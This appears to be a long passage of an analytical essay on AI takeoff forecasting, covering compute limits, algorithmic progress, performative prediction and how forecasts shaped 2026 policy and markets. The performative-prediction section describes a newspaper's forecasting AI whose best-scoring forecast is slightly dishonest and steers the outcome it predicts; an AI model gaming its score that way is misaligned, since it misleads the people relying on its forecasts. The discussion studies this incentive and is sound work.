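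More data will distinguish a steady rate of progress from a growing one, but slowly. On METR's graph, Anthropic's index was rising by about 29 points a year. The index will gain 14.5 points in six months if that rate holds, and about 16 if the rate grows by 50 per cent a year. That 1.6-point difference is no larger than the one dprkay found between public and unreleased models with the same date. After a full year the difference would be nearly 7 points, which should be visible unless the benchmarks have become too easy by then.

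Comparing companies could show sooner whether the cause is a training method that others can copy or feedback from AI into AI research. If it is a training method, each developer's progress should speed up once and then continue at a steady rate. If it is feedback, progress should keep accelerating, most of all where researchers have the best AI and enough compute to test its ideas. Companies would also have to publish how much compute they use for reinforcement learning and for experiments, because a growing research budget can produce the same curve as feedback.

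Until then, a forecaster has to allow for both outcomes. Over two years, time horizons grow about 11-fold if they double every 7 months and more than 100-fold if they double every 3.5, so choosing the wrong rate makes the forecast about ten times too high or too low. Even a temporary speed-up would make later milestones arrive earlier. After two years at the faster pace, AI would be two years ahead of the old trend, and it would stay two years ahead if growth then returned to its earlier rate.

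## A limit on compute as a test of takeoff models

Forecasters have begun to use takeoff models to judge a policy as well as predict dates. In August 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week later, suggests several. One would require AI companies to spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, leaving 5 per cent for making AI more capable. The group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would, so the rule in effect leaves companies about 10 per cent.

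Extending a trend does not help judge a limit on compute. When Ho and colleagues extended their capability index to October 2028, the result corresponded to a time horizon of about 17 weeks. Their equation does not include compute, so the forecast is the same with or without a limit. Takeoff models do include compute, but their answers are useful only if their other relationships still hold once the limit is in force, and the Lucas critique calls that into question.

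### Simulating a training run

Davidson's model, GATE and the first version of the AI Futures Model all calculate effective compute by multiplying the training compute used so far by the efficiency of today's algorithms. This works well enough when both grow smoothly, but not when compute suddenly falls.

Suppose a company has spent 100 units of compute on its best model and adds 50 a year. It then doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, just as a new limit cuts its training compute tenfold, to 5 units a year. The right total after a year is 100 + 5 × 2 = 110, compared with 100 + 50 × 2 = 200 without the limit. There are two ways to put the limit into the older formula, and both give the wrong answer. Dividing the existing total by ten gives 10 × 2 = 20, as if the company had deleted its best model. Leaving the total alone gives 105 × 2 = 210 after a year, as if the new algorithms had also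 improved the training done before they were discovered.

In its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project began simulating the leading AI model's training run in this way, partly to estimate the effects of compute limits. The change made takeoff somewhat slower in all its forecasts, because a company has to use compute to train a model with a new algorithm before it benefits from the algorithm.

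*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the modified model to estimate that a tenfold cut in compute would make takeoff about 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8. The baseline is a company whose compute and staff stop growing at the same moment. The delay would be longer relative to a company that keeps growing.

The post's assumptions lead to a simple formula:

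slowdown = cut^((ζ + β) ÷ (1 + β))

Here ζ is how strongly research effort depends on compute for experiments, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. For example, if ζ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort about fourfold. With less compute for training, the company also needs algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient to reach any given capability, and those algorithms are harder to find. Together, these effects make progress 6 times slower.

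The 70 and 25 per cent rule might be a smaller cut than this. If a company had been using half its compute for research and training, a drop to 10 per cent would be a fivefold cut, which the same formula converts to a 3.5-fold slowdown. The effect would also fade, because the rule limits only shares of compute. If total compute kept growing fourfold a year, it would make up for even a tenfold cut in about 20 months.

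Most of the uncertainty in the estimate of 6 comes from the current rate of software progress. The other important input is ζ, which the forecasters estimated by polling AI researchers. Compute grew several-fold a year during those researchers' recent careers, so they have little experience of the conditions they were asked about. The simulation also treats all training as one continuous run. Real companies sometimes have to restart training from scratch, which would take much longer under a compute limit, so on this point the model probably understates the slowdown.

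### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

The usual estimate that algorithms improve about 3-fold a year comes from a period when training compute grew about 4-fold a year. Both grew steadily, so, as in Haavelmo's problem of the quiet period, the trends alone can't show whether algorithmic progress would continue without more compute.

One study estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later trained small networks with and without the main improvements of those years and measured how much computation each one saved. Together, the tested improvements reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Even with generous estimates from other research for improvements they did not test, the total factor was less than 100.

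They then compared transformers, the design behind most current language models, with LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives a 352-fold reduction in the computation needed from switching to an early kind of transformer. A better balance between network size and data, which also matters more at scale, gives a further 3.7-fold reduction, and the remaining improvements give another 2.6-fold reduction.

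These factors multiply to about 3,360. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88 per cent of the gain depends on scale. Much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may therefore have come from growing compute, which increased the gains from a few old inventions every year. A developer limited to small training runs would have seen perhaps a 20-fold improvement over the period.

The extrapolation is long and starts from networks that are tiny by today's standards. It is also sensitive to how well the LSTMs were tuned, and it stops in 2023, before the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. I trust the figure of 88 per cent less than the finding that scale matters.

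### Slower compute, slower algorithms

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use Jones's equation with compute for experiments as the only research input. In the long run, algorithms then improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of that compute. If compute for training and compute for experiments grow together, halving their growth rate also halves that of the time horizon. If human researchers are added to the equation, the time horizon's growth rate falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

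A numerical example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, so effective compute grows 12-fold a year and takes 2.8 years to rise a thousandfold. A limit then cuts compute growth from 4-fold a year to 2-fold.

If algorithmic progress is independent of compute, effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6-fold a year, and the thousandfold increase takes 3.9 years. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, algorithms improve only 1.7-fold a year once growth has settled at its new rate. Effective compute then grows 3.5-fold a year, and the increase takes 5.6 years. The limit therefore delays the increase by 1.1 years on the first assumption and 2.8 years on the second. The gap widens as the limit gets tighter. If compute stopped growing altogether, the thousandfold increase would take 6.3 years on the first assumption.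 On the second, algorithmic progress would slow towards zero.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their equation to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80 per cent reliability on those tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown.

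These dates depend on assumptions that later evidence has weakened. The derivation assumes that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. METR has since found that time horizons sped up in 2024, and it did not attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to faster growth in training compute. If progress can speed up without a matching rise in compute growth, it may not slow in proportion when compute growth slows. The equation also assumes that AI researchers can't replace experiments, which rules out a software intelligence explosion, so it provides no evidence about whether a limit on compute would prevent one.

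### Inventing a method and profiting from it

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found contrary evidence. He listed 36 innovations used to train two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute it took to develop each one. About half would have been possible under either a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 or a cap of eight H100s, a common AI chip. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

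This can be reconciled with the work on scale, because Barnett measured the compute needed to invent a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the benefit of using it. Both studies include the transformer. Its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 operations and a single machine with eight chips, which even a strict cap would allow. But most of its value appeared in training runs hundreds of times larger. Under a cap, researchers might invent a method as important as the transformer but get little benefit from it, or not even notice that it was better than existing methods.

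Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 10^24 operations, and a cap that would have allowed half of the past innovations would allow far fewer new ones.

### Would researchers change direction?

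The argument so far does not involve expectations. A constant 3-fold rate of algorithmic progress is a reduced form, and a limit on compute invalidates it just as a tax change invalidated the reduced form from Christ's model. Modellers can fix this by including experiments and scale in their equations, as the AI Futures Model partly does.

An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues raises a problem that is closer to the Lucas critique. They consider an extreme case in which

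capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If a limit holds T at 10, capability can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms become. In this case a limit would eventually stop progress, even with fully automated research.

But they also suggest another reason past algorithms may have favoured large training runs: researchers expected compute to keep growing. A company that will have ten times as much compute in two years has little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a small run. A lasting limit on compute would give it a strong reason to look for them, and the dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues measured might weaken. Barnett likewise expects scarcity to push researchers towards methods that need less compute.

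If this is right, a model with a fixed rate of algorithmic progress understates the effect of a limit, and a model with a fixed dependence on scale overstates it. Researchers would change direction more or less depending on how long they expected the limit to last. A one-year pause gives them little reason to abandon methods that will be useful when it ends, just as firms respond differently to temporary and permanent tax credits. A modeller therefore can't simulate a ten-year limit by running a model of a one-year limit for longer.

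### How companies might adapt

Companies would also respond in other ways. The table shows whether each response makes the true slowdown larger or smaller than a model that ignores it would estimate.

| Response | True slowdown |
|---|---|
| Doing more training and generating more data before the limit starts | Smaller |
| Moving compute to uses that the limit does not cover | Smaller |
| Buying AI-generated data from customers | Smaller |
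| Designing algorithms for small training runs | Smaller |
| Moving development to another country | Smaller worldwide |
| Buying fewer chips because they are less profitable | Larger |
| Keeping spare chips ready for the end of the limit | Smaller once the limit ends |

Stockpiling before a limit on compute could matter a great deal, because one extra month of training at full speed is worth ten months after a tenfold cut. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might generate training data ahead of even a complete pause. It proposes to ban them from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, because an outside firm could otherwise generate the data for them while counting as a customer.

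The effect of moving compute between uses depends on what the law limits. If it limits only training runs, a company can run more experiments or let its AI work longer on each problem. If it limits total compute, the company can protect training by cutting other uses. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that companies could keep increasing training compute 5-fold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slows, by giving training a larger share. Someone looking only at training runs during those years might conclude that the limit had failed.

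The effect of a US limit on foreign competitors is harder to predict. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about 4 to 8 months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. Chinese companies learn partly from American models and methods, so a US limit would slow them too. A model of one leading company leaves out both this effect, which would make the worldwide slowdown larger, and the relocation, which would make it smaller.

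Most of the responses in the table reduce the slowdown, which suggests that a simulated factor of 6 is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. Investment is the main exception, because companies that expect a limit to last may cancel data centres, and progress would stay slower for some time after a government lifted the limit. If companies expect the limit to end soon, they may keep their chips. The AI Futures Project warns that a stock of chips not used for AI development could cause a very fast takeoff when an international agreement collapses.

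### Which parameters would survive

A good reply to all this is that the Lucas critique applies to people, while much of a takeoff model describes machines. A network with a given design, trained on given data, reaches the same accuracy whatever its developers expect the government to do. The relationship between compute and accuracy, which researchers call a scaling law, is more like Haavelmo's laws of friction than a consumption function.

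Whitfill and colleagues tested one such relationship in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers varied the compute but kept the algorithms nearly the same. The time horizon rose with training compute at about the same rate in both families, over roughly four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95 per cent after they adjusted for how well each developer had balanced network size and data.

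That supports the reply, with some reservations. Two families are a small sample, and the gains seemed to level off at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the leveling off, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon under OpenAI's projections rose from two years to seven. A scaling law also holds only for a particular way of training. A widely used law from 2020 implied that developers should put most additional compute into larger networks. Later work showed that data should grow just as fast as network size, and that the earlier law was wrong partly because it was based on small networks. The relationship between compute and capability across the industry therefore depended on which law developers followed, even though the networks themselves had not changed.

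The reply therefore protects some of a takeoff model's parameters and not others.

| Parameter | Under a strict limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How often chips fail | Stable | Mostly physical |
| Gain from more compute with a fixed training method | Stable within the tested range | Does not depend on expectations |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find | Uncertain | May differ for small-scale methods |
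| How easily AI labour replaces experiments | Uncertain | No data with so little compute per researcher |
| Yearly rate of algorithmic progress | Likely to change | Depends on experiments and scale |
| Division of compute between training, experiments and use | Likely to change | Companies choose it |
| Growth of spending and staff | Likely to change | Depends on expected profits |

Companies can change the division of compute quickly, even without a new law. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The simulated tenfold cut assumes that a company reduces training, experiments and AI researchers in equal proportion. A company free to choose would cut whatever it valued least, so progress would slow less than simulated.

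The stable parameters are enough to answer some questions fairly reliably, such as how much less capable a model would be if its developer trained it by the same method with a tenth of the compute. The length of the delay depends on the parameters in the lower half of the table, and estimating those requires evidence from companies that have faced a limit. The AI Futures Project recommends trial rules, starting with a requirement to spend 5 to 20 per cent of compute on published safety research. Such a trial would show how companies reallocate their compute. But it would reveal little about how researchers would respond to losing nine-tenths of it, because a company that keeps at least 80 per cent for other purposes has no need to redesign its algorithms.

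## Forecasts that change what companies and governments do

A published forecast can change what companies and governments do even if every rule stays the same. The Lucas critique is about how people respond to a new policy, such as a limit on compute that companies have to obey, whereas this problem is about how they respond to the prediction itself. A takeoff model could describe perfectly how companies would react to every possible law and still give the wrong date for takeoff, because Congress read the forecast and passed a law it would not otherwise have passed.

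The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought this made economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he argued in 1928 that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that proved it wrong. One of his examples was Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Professor Moriarty. If Moriarty expects Holmes to take the train to Dover, he will wait there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can anticipate that, Holmes can anticipate Moriarty's response, and so on without end.

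### A forecast that survives publication

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that Morgenstern's conclusion was too strong. (Modigliani later helped build the Fed-MIT-Penn model.) The paper distinguished a private prediction, which nobody else sees, from a public one, which can alter events, and found that a public prediction can still come true under some conditions. Herbert Simon found the same that year for election forecasts, where voters may join the likely winner or rally to the underdog.

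Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p that AI will cause a particular disaster within ten years. If nobody worries about it, the probability is 0.8. A higher published figure makes governments and companies more careful, so

actual probability = 0.8 − 0.5p

Suppose people take precautions when they believe a forecast, so that publishing a probability p for an event changes its actual probability to 0.8 − 0.5p. If a forecaster publishes 0.8, the probability falls to 0.4 and the forecast is wrong because people believed it. Publishing 0.4 is also wrong, because people then take fewer precautions and the probability is 0.6. The forecast matches the actual probability only if p = 0.8 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.53.

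The general proof assumes only that the actual probability changes continuously as the forecast rises. At a forecast of 0, the actual probability can't be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some forecast from 0 to 1.

The proof shows that such a forecast exists, but Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that finding it requires knowing how people will respond, including how much they will believe the forecast. If people in the example respond only half as strongly, the formula becomes 0.8 − 0.25p and the consistent forecast is 0.64. A forecaster who expected full belief and published 0.53 would be 13 percentage points too low.

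Continuity is also a stronger assumption than it sounds. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some authors think real social responses are rarely continuous. Suppose that Congress passes a safety law if the published probability of disaster is 50 per cent or more, and that the law cuts the actual probability from 80 to 20 per cent. Any forecast below 50 per cent is then too low and any forecast of 50 per cent or more is too high, so no published forecast can be correct. One reply is that nobody knows exactly what would persuade Congress. If the chance of a law rises gradually with the forecast, the probability of disaster falls gradually, and a consistent forecast exists again. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only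 a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, handles the jumps by letting the forecaster choose between forecasts at random. In the example, the forecaster could publish 49.9 per cent half the time and 50 per cent the other half. The disaster would then happen in 80 per cent of the first group of cases and 20 per cent of the second. That is 50 per cent overall, which matches the average forecast closely enough to pass a test that can't distinguish 49.9 from 50. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can find such forecasts from repeated outcomes, however abruptly people respond. This is useful to a hospital predicting heart disease in thousands of patients, but not to anyone forecasting AI takeoff, which will happen at most once.

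### When several forecasts can come true

In the disaster example, a higher forecast makes the event less likely. A forecast can also make an event more likely, and then several different forecasts may all be correct.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability of a run is

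p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The second term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so publishing a forecast of 10, 60 or 90 per cent makes that the actual probability. The bank is the same in all three cases. The 60 per cent forecast is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 70 per cent, the actual probability is about 72, and if the newspaper keeps updating its forecast to match, the forecast rises to 90. If it starts at 50 per cent, the same updating lowers the forecast to 10.

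Suppose that if investors expect full automation by 2030, they will buy enough AI chips to bring it about in 2029, but if they expect it later, they will buy fewer and it will arrive in 2035. Either forecast, 2029 or 2035, would be right if investors believed it, and a forecaster could not use past data to choose which to publish.

Palacio-Vera's model distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, from "trackers", who do the same, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, people correct their expectations after each error, and a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle to a correct forecast is the forecaster's credibility. AI companies that speed up because they expect their rivals to do so are trackers. A government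 that relaxes because it expects other governments to deal with the danger is closer to a hermit, and the same AI forecast can reach both.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem in 2020 under the name performative prediction. A model's predictions can change the data it is meant to predict, a possibility that the usual theory of machine learning leaves out. For example, when a video site predicts that you will like a video, it puts the video at the top of the page, which makes you more likely to watch it. A traffic app that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

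Companies commonly retrain their models when the data changes. In the disaster example, a forecaster who published 0.8 and then kept replacing it with the latest actual probability would publish 0.4, 0.6, 0.5, 0.55 and so on, halving the error each time until the forecast settled at 0.53. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the general condition for this to work. For a single number like this one, the outcome must move by less than the forecast does. If people overreact, the retrained forecast can swing back and forth without settling.

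A model that has settled is "performatively stable", meaning that no other model would do better on the data its own predictions produce, but it may still be a poor model. Suppose an event always happens when the forecaster says 100 per cent, never happens when the forecaster says 0, and happens half the time when the forecaster says 50. A forecaster who always says 50 will look perfectly calibrated, but could have been right every time by saying 0 or 100. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass every test of this kind of validity and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

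Forecasters can therefore be accurate in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. Learning means finding the patterns in current data. Steering means pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict, and forecasters who are rewarded for accuracy have a reason to do it.

In the bank run example, the best-scoring forecast is slightly dishonest and nearly guarantees the run. A common penalty for a forecast is the square of the gap between the published probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest forecast of 10 or 90 per cent has an expected penalty of 0.09. But if the newspaper puts the probability of a run at 100 per cent, the actual probability is 94.6 per cent and the expected penalty is only 0.054. For events that either happen or don't, Oesterheld and colleagues can design penalties that bring the best-scoring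 forecast as close as they like to an honest one, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes, and a forecast of the year in which takeoff happens has many possible outcomes.

Most people who publish AI forecasts have little power over how AI develops. An AI company has much more, because it can buy the chips and hire the staff that make its forecast come true.

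### Who has acted on AI forecasts

Showing that powerful people have read AI forecasts is much easier than showing that they acted differently as a result. The best-known case is the *AI 2027* scenario, released in April 2025. Within a few weeks, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to its website and a talk at OpenAI.

That May, the US Vice President, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". He didn't name the paper, but the guest was Kokotajlo (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause (thezvi, *AI #117*). Vance's remark about the paper is good evidence that the scenario reached the White House, but it is no evidence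 that anyone there changed a decision because of it. A reader worried about China could also take the scenario as a reason to go faster.

In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, makes the much stronger claim that the US has built its national policy, and is rebuilding its economy, around the belief that human-level AI is imminent. He adds that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry when Kokotajlo's date moved later. Krishnan's reaction suggests he had been paying attention. But Marcus names no policy that would have been different without the scenario, and AI companies were making similar predictions themselves.

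Officials sometimes describe a change in their expectations without saying where it came from. thezvi quotes Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, as saying in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She now expected this in 2026. Forecasts evidently mattered to her view of the budget, but her remark can't be traced to a particular one.

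Congress's reaction in September 2026 is better documented. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that members reacted to warnings from people at Anthropic that AI could end humanity, and that one House Democrat wanted to act "with urgency". Four days later, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The following week, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

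The timing makes it very likely that the warnings moved AI up the agenda. It is weaker evidence that quantitative forecasts did, because a warning from an insider can persuade people who have never seen a takeoff model. Kokotajlo did give a Senate subcommittee a forecast on 30 September, when he guessed that there was about a 50 per cent chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). But by then the senators had other reasons for concern, such as an attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by a "Swarm" about a thousand strong, which Kokotajlo himself mentioned.

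Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI might be calling for a slowdown because they are spending so much, rather than because they fear disaster. Both motives could be at work, and a company's public statements aren't enough to tell them apart.

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law. Each would let the government block dangerous models, the newsletter Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027. In November, some weeks after Kokotajlo's testimony, the AI Futures Project's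 forecasters moved their dates earlier and said they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. If 2027 ends without one, they could blame the Act only if companies had slowed down before those measures took effect.

### Acting on expected capability

Investors reacted to an AI scenario that Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published in February 2026. The story is set in June 2028, when AI has put masses of office workers out of work and the economy is shrinking. Citrini labelled it a scenario, not a prediction. On the next trading day, shares in DoorDash and American Express, which the story mentioned, fell by at least 6 per cent, and shares in Uber, Mastercard and Visa fell by at least 4 per cent. *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) called the fall perhaps the first market dip "partly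 caused by a self-published work of fiction".

IBM's 13 per cent fall, its worst day since 2000, is poor evidence of the scenario's influence. Vlastelica and Ford report in *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade* that on the same day Anthropic said its coding tool could help to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. The writer Nassim Taleb also warned of bankruptcies among software companies. The falls at DoorDash and the payment companies are easier to connect to the scenario, although fears about AI had been shaking share prices for weeks. Comparing the companies the scenario named with similar ones it left out would give a better estimate of its effect.

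Even a large effect on share prices would not make the story self-fulfilling, because it predicted mass unemployment, which cheaper DoorDash shares don't cause. The story might even have helped to prevent what it predicted, since a founder of DoorDash responded that the industry would have to adapt.

Forecasts could affect AI progress more directly through investment in data centres, because the chips that investors buy make progress faster. Marcus calls *AI 2027* practically marketing material for companies that want to raise money by persuading investors that human-level AI is close. This is plausible, but none of the evidence here connects a particular investment to a published forecast, and investors can also look at a company's revenue and try its products. Still, they are paying for capabilities they expect, so a forecast that changes their expectations could change the pace of AI.

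Anthropic has acted formally on its own forecast. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed from current models. METR had published its assessment of the company five days earlier, but the dates alone don't show that the assessment caused the statement, since Anthropic already had the data METR used.

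Letting an expectation trigger a safety rule makes sense because a company that waits until it can measure the acceleration may have little time left to prepare. But outsiders can't easily check the expectation, particularly when the company has redacted much of the relevant evidence. Anthropic also builds the future models it is forecasting, so its forecast is partly a statement of its own plans. If it later decided to slow down, the expected acceleration might never appear, and applying the rule early would look like a mistake.

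### Forecasting only what happens without a slowdown

The AI Futures Project's forecasters also want to change the outcome they predict. On a podcast from the legal website Lawfare, Kokotajlo discussed *AI 2040: Plan A*, his group's proposal for delaying superintelligence. If governments adopted it, his forecasts of early superintelligence would turn out to be wrong.

Until August 2026, it was unclear whether the group's dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention. Its documentation implied that they did, but the forecasters had not thought much about it, and some had assumed that there would be no such slowdowns. The group then decided that all its forecasts would be for what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. By contrast, when the forecasting company FutureSearch studied the *AI 2027* models in 2025, it counted government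 intervention among its reasons for expecting superhuman coders later.

The conditional forecast is clearer because it separates disagreements about technology from disagreements about politics. It is also the forecast a government needs when deciding whether to act. In the disaster example, the self-consistent forecast is 53 per cent, but the danger is 80 per cent if the government does nothing. A minister who read 53 per cent as the risk of doing nothing would underestimate the case for a new law. The 80 per cent also stays correct however strongly people react to it, because their reaction can change whether the government acts, but not what would happen if it did nothing.

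This protection works only against responses that slow AI down. If investors buy more chips because a forecast gives an early date, development is still going as fast as is technically feasible, and the date moves closer. The group's conditional forecasts can therefore still be self-fulfilling, even though a law passed in response to them can't make them wrong.

The drawback is that a conditional forecast doesn't give the chance that something will actually happen. In August, Halstead gave a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if nothing slows development. Suppose that is exactly right, so that six of ten equally likely futures would have an Automated Coder by then without a slowdown. If governments in three of those six see how fast AI is moving and delay it past 2030, the actual chance is 30 per cent, which is the figure someone needs when choosing a career or planning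 a pension.

The condition is also hard to define. Local opposition to a data centre, a company's decision to test a model for another month and a shortage of electricians all slow AI down a little. Unless forecasters say in advance which delays count, they can excuse almost any wrong forecast by pointing to one of them. The Bank of England had a similar problem with its furlough forecast, but everyone could see that the government had renewed the scheme.

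### Scoring a warning that works

Suppose the forecaster in the disaster example publishes the private estimate of 80 per cent, governments act, and the disaster doesn't happen. Under the usual squared penalty, where lower is better, the warning gets a very poor score of 0.64. A rival who said 20 per cent, and whom everyone ignored, scores 0.04 because governments took precautions that the rival's forecast would have discouraged.

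Rewarding the forecaster for making the world safer doesn't solve the problem either. The table uses the same formula and assumes that people respond only to the forecast shown.

| Published probability | Actual probability of disaster | Expected penalty for inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

A forecaster judged on accuracy would publish about 53 per cent, while one judged on how much the forecast reduced the danger would claim that disaster was certain. The exaggeration reduces the danger only while people believe it. After a few such claims, they would respond less to the next warning, even an honest one.

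A better approach is to publish separate forecasts with and without a stated policy, and a third for the chance that governments adopt it. The forecaster above might give an 80 per cent chance of disaster without a law, a 20 per cent chance with one, and a 60 per cent chance that the law passes. If the law passes and no disaster follows, the second and third forecasts both score well. Nobody can score the first directly, but the forecaster isn't penalised for it.

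The 80 per cent figure still needs supporting evidence. Otherwise, a forecaster could give any frightening number for what would happen without a policy that was sure to pass. The best evidence is how accurate the takeoff model's interim predictions, such as coding uplift, were before anyone acted. After a law takes effect, researchers can check whether progress slowed by about as much as the model predicted. If development had already stalled a year before the law, the warning was probably wrong, and the law does not explain why it failed to come true.

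Scoring only the cases in which nobody intervened makes good forecasts look bad. In three of the ten imagined futures, governments delayed AI because it was moving fast. Only three of the other seven, or 43 per cent, have an Automated Coder by January 2030. The correct forecast of 60 per cent would therefore seem too high, because governments intervened in futures where an Automated Coder would otherwise have arrived by then.

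No method will fully settle how to score a forecast about a single takeoff. But a forecaster who wants credit for a successful warning should be able to name a specific action that was taken before the predicted date, was large enough to explain the delay, and was among those the forecaster had said in advance would count. As of early December 2026, no bill before Congress meets that standard, because none has become law.
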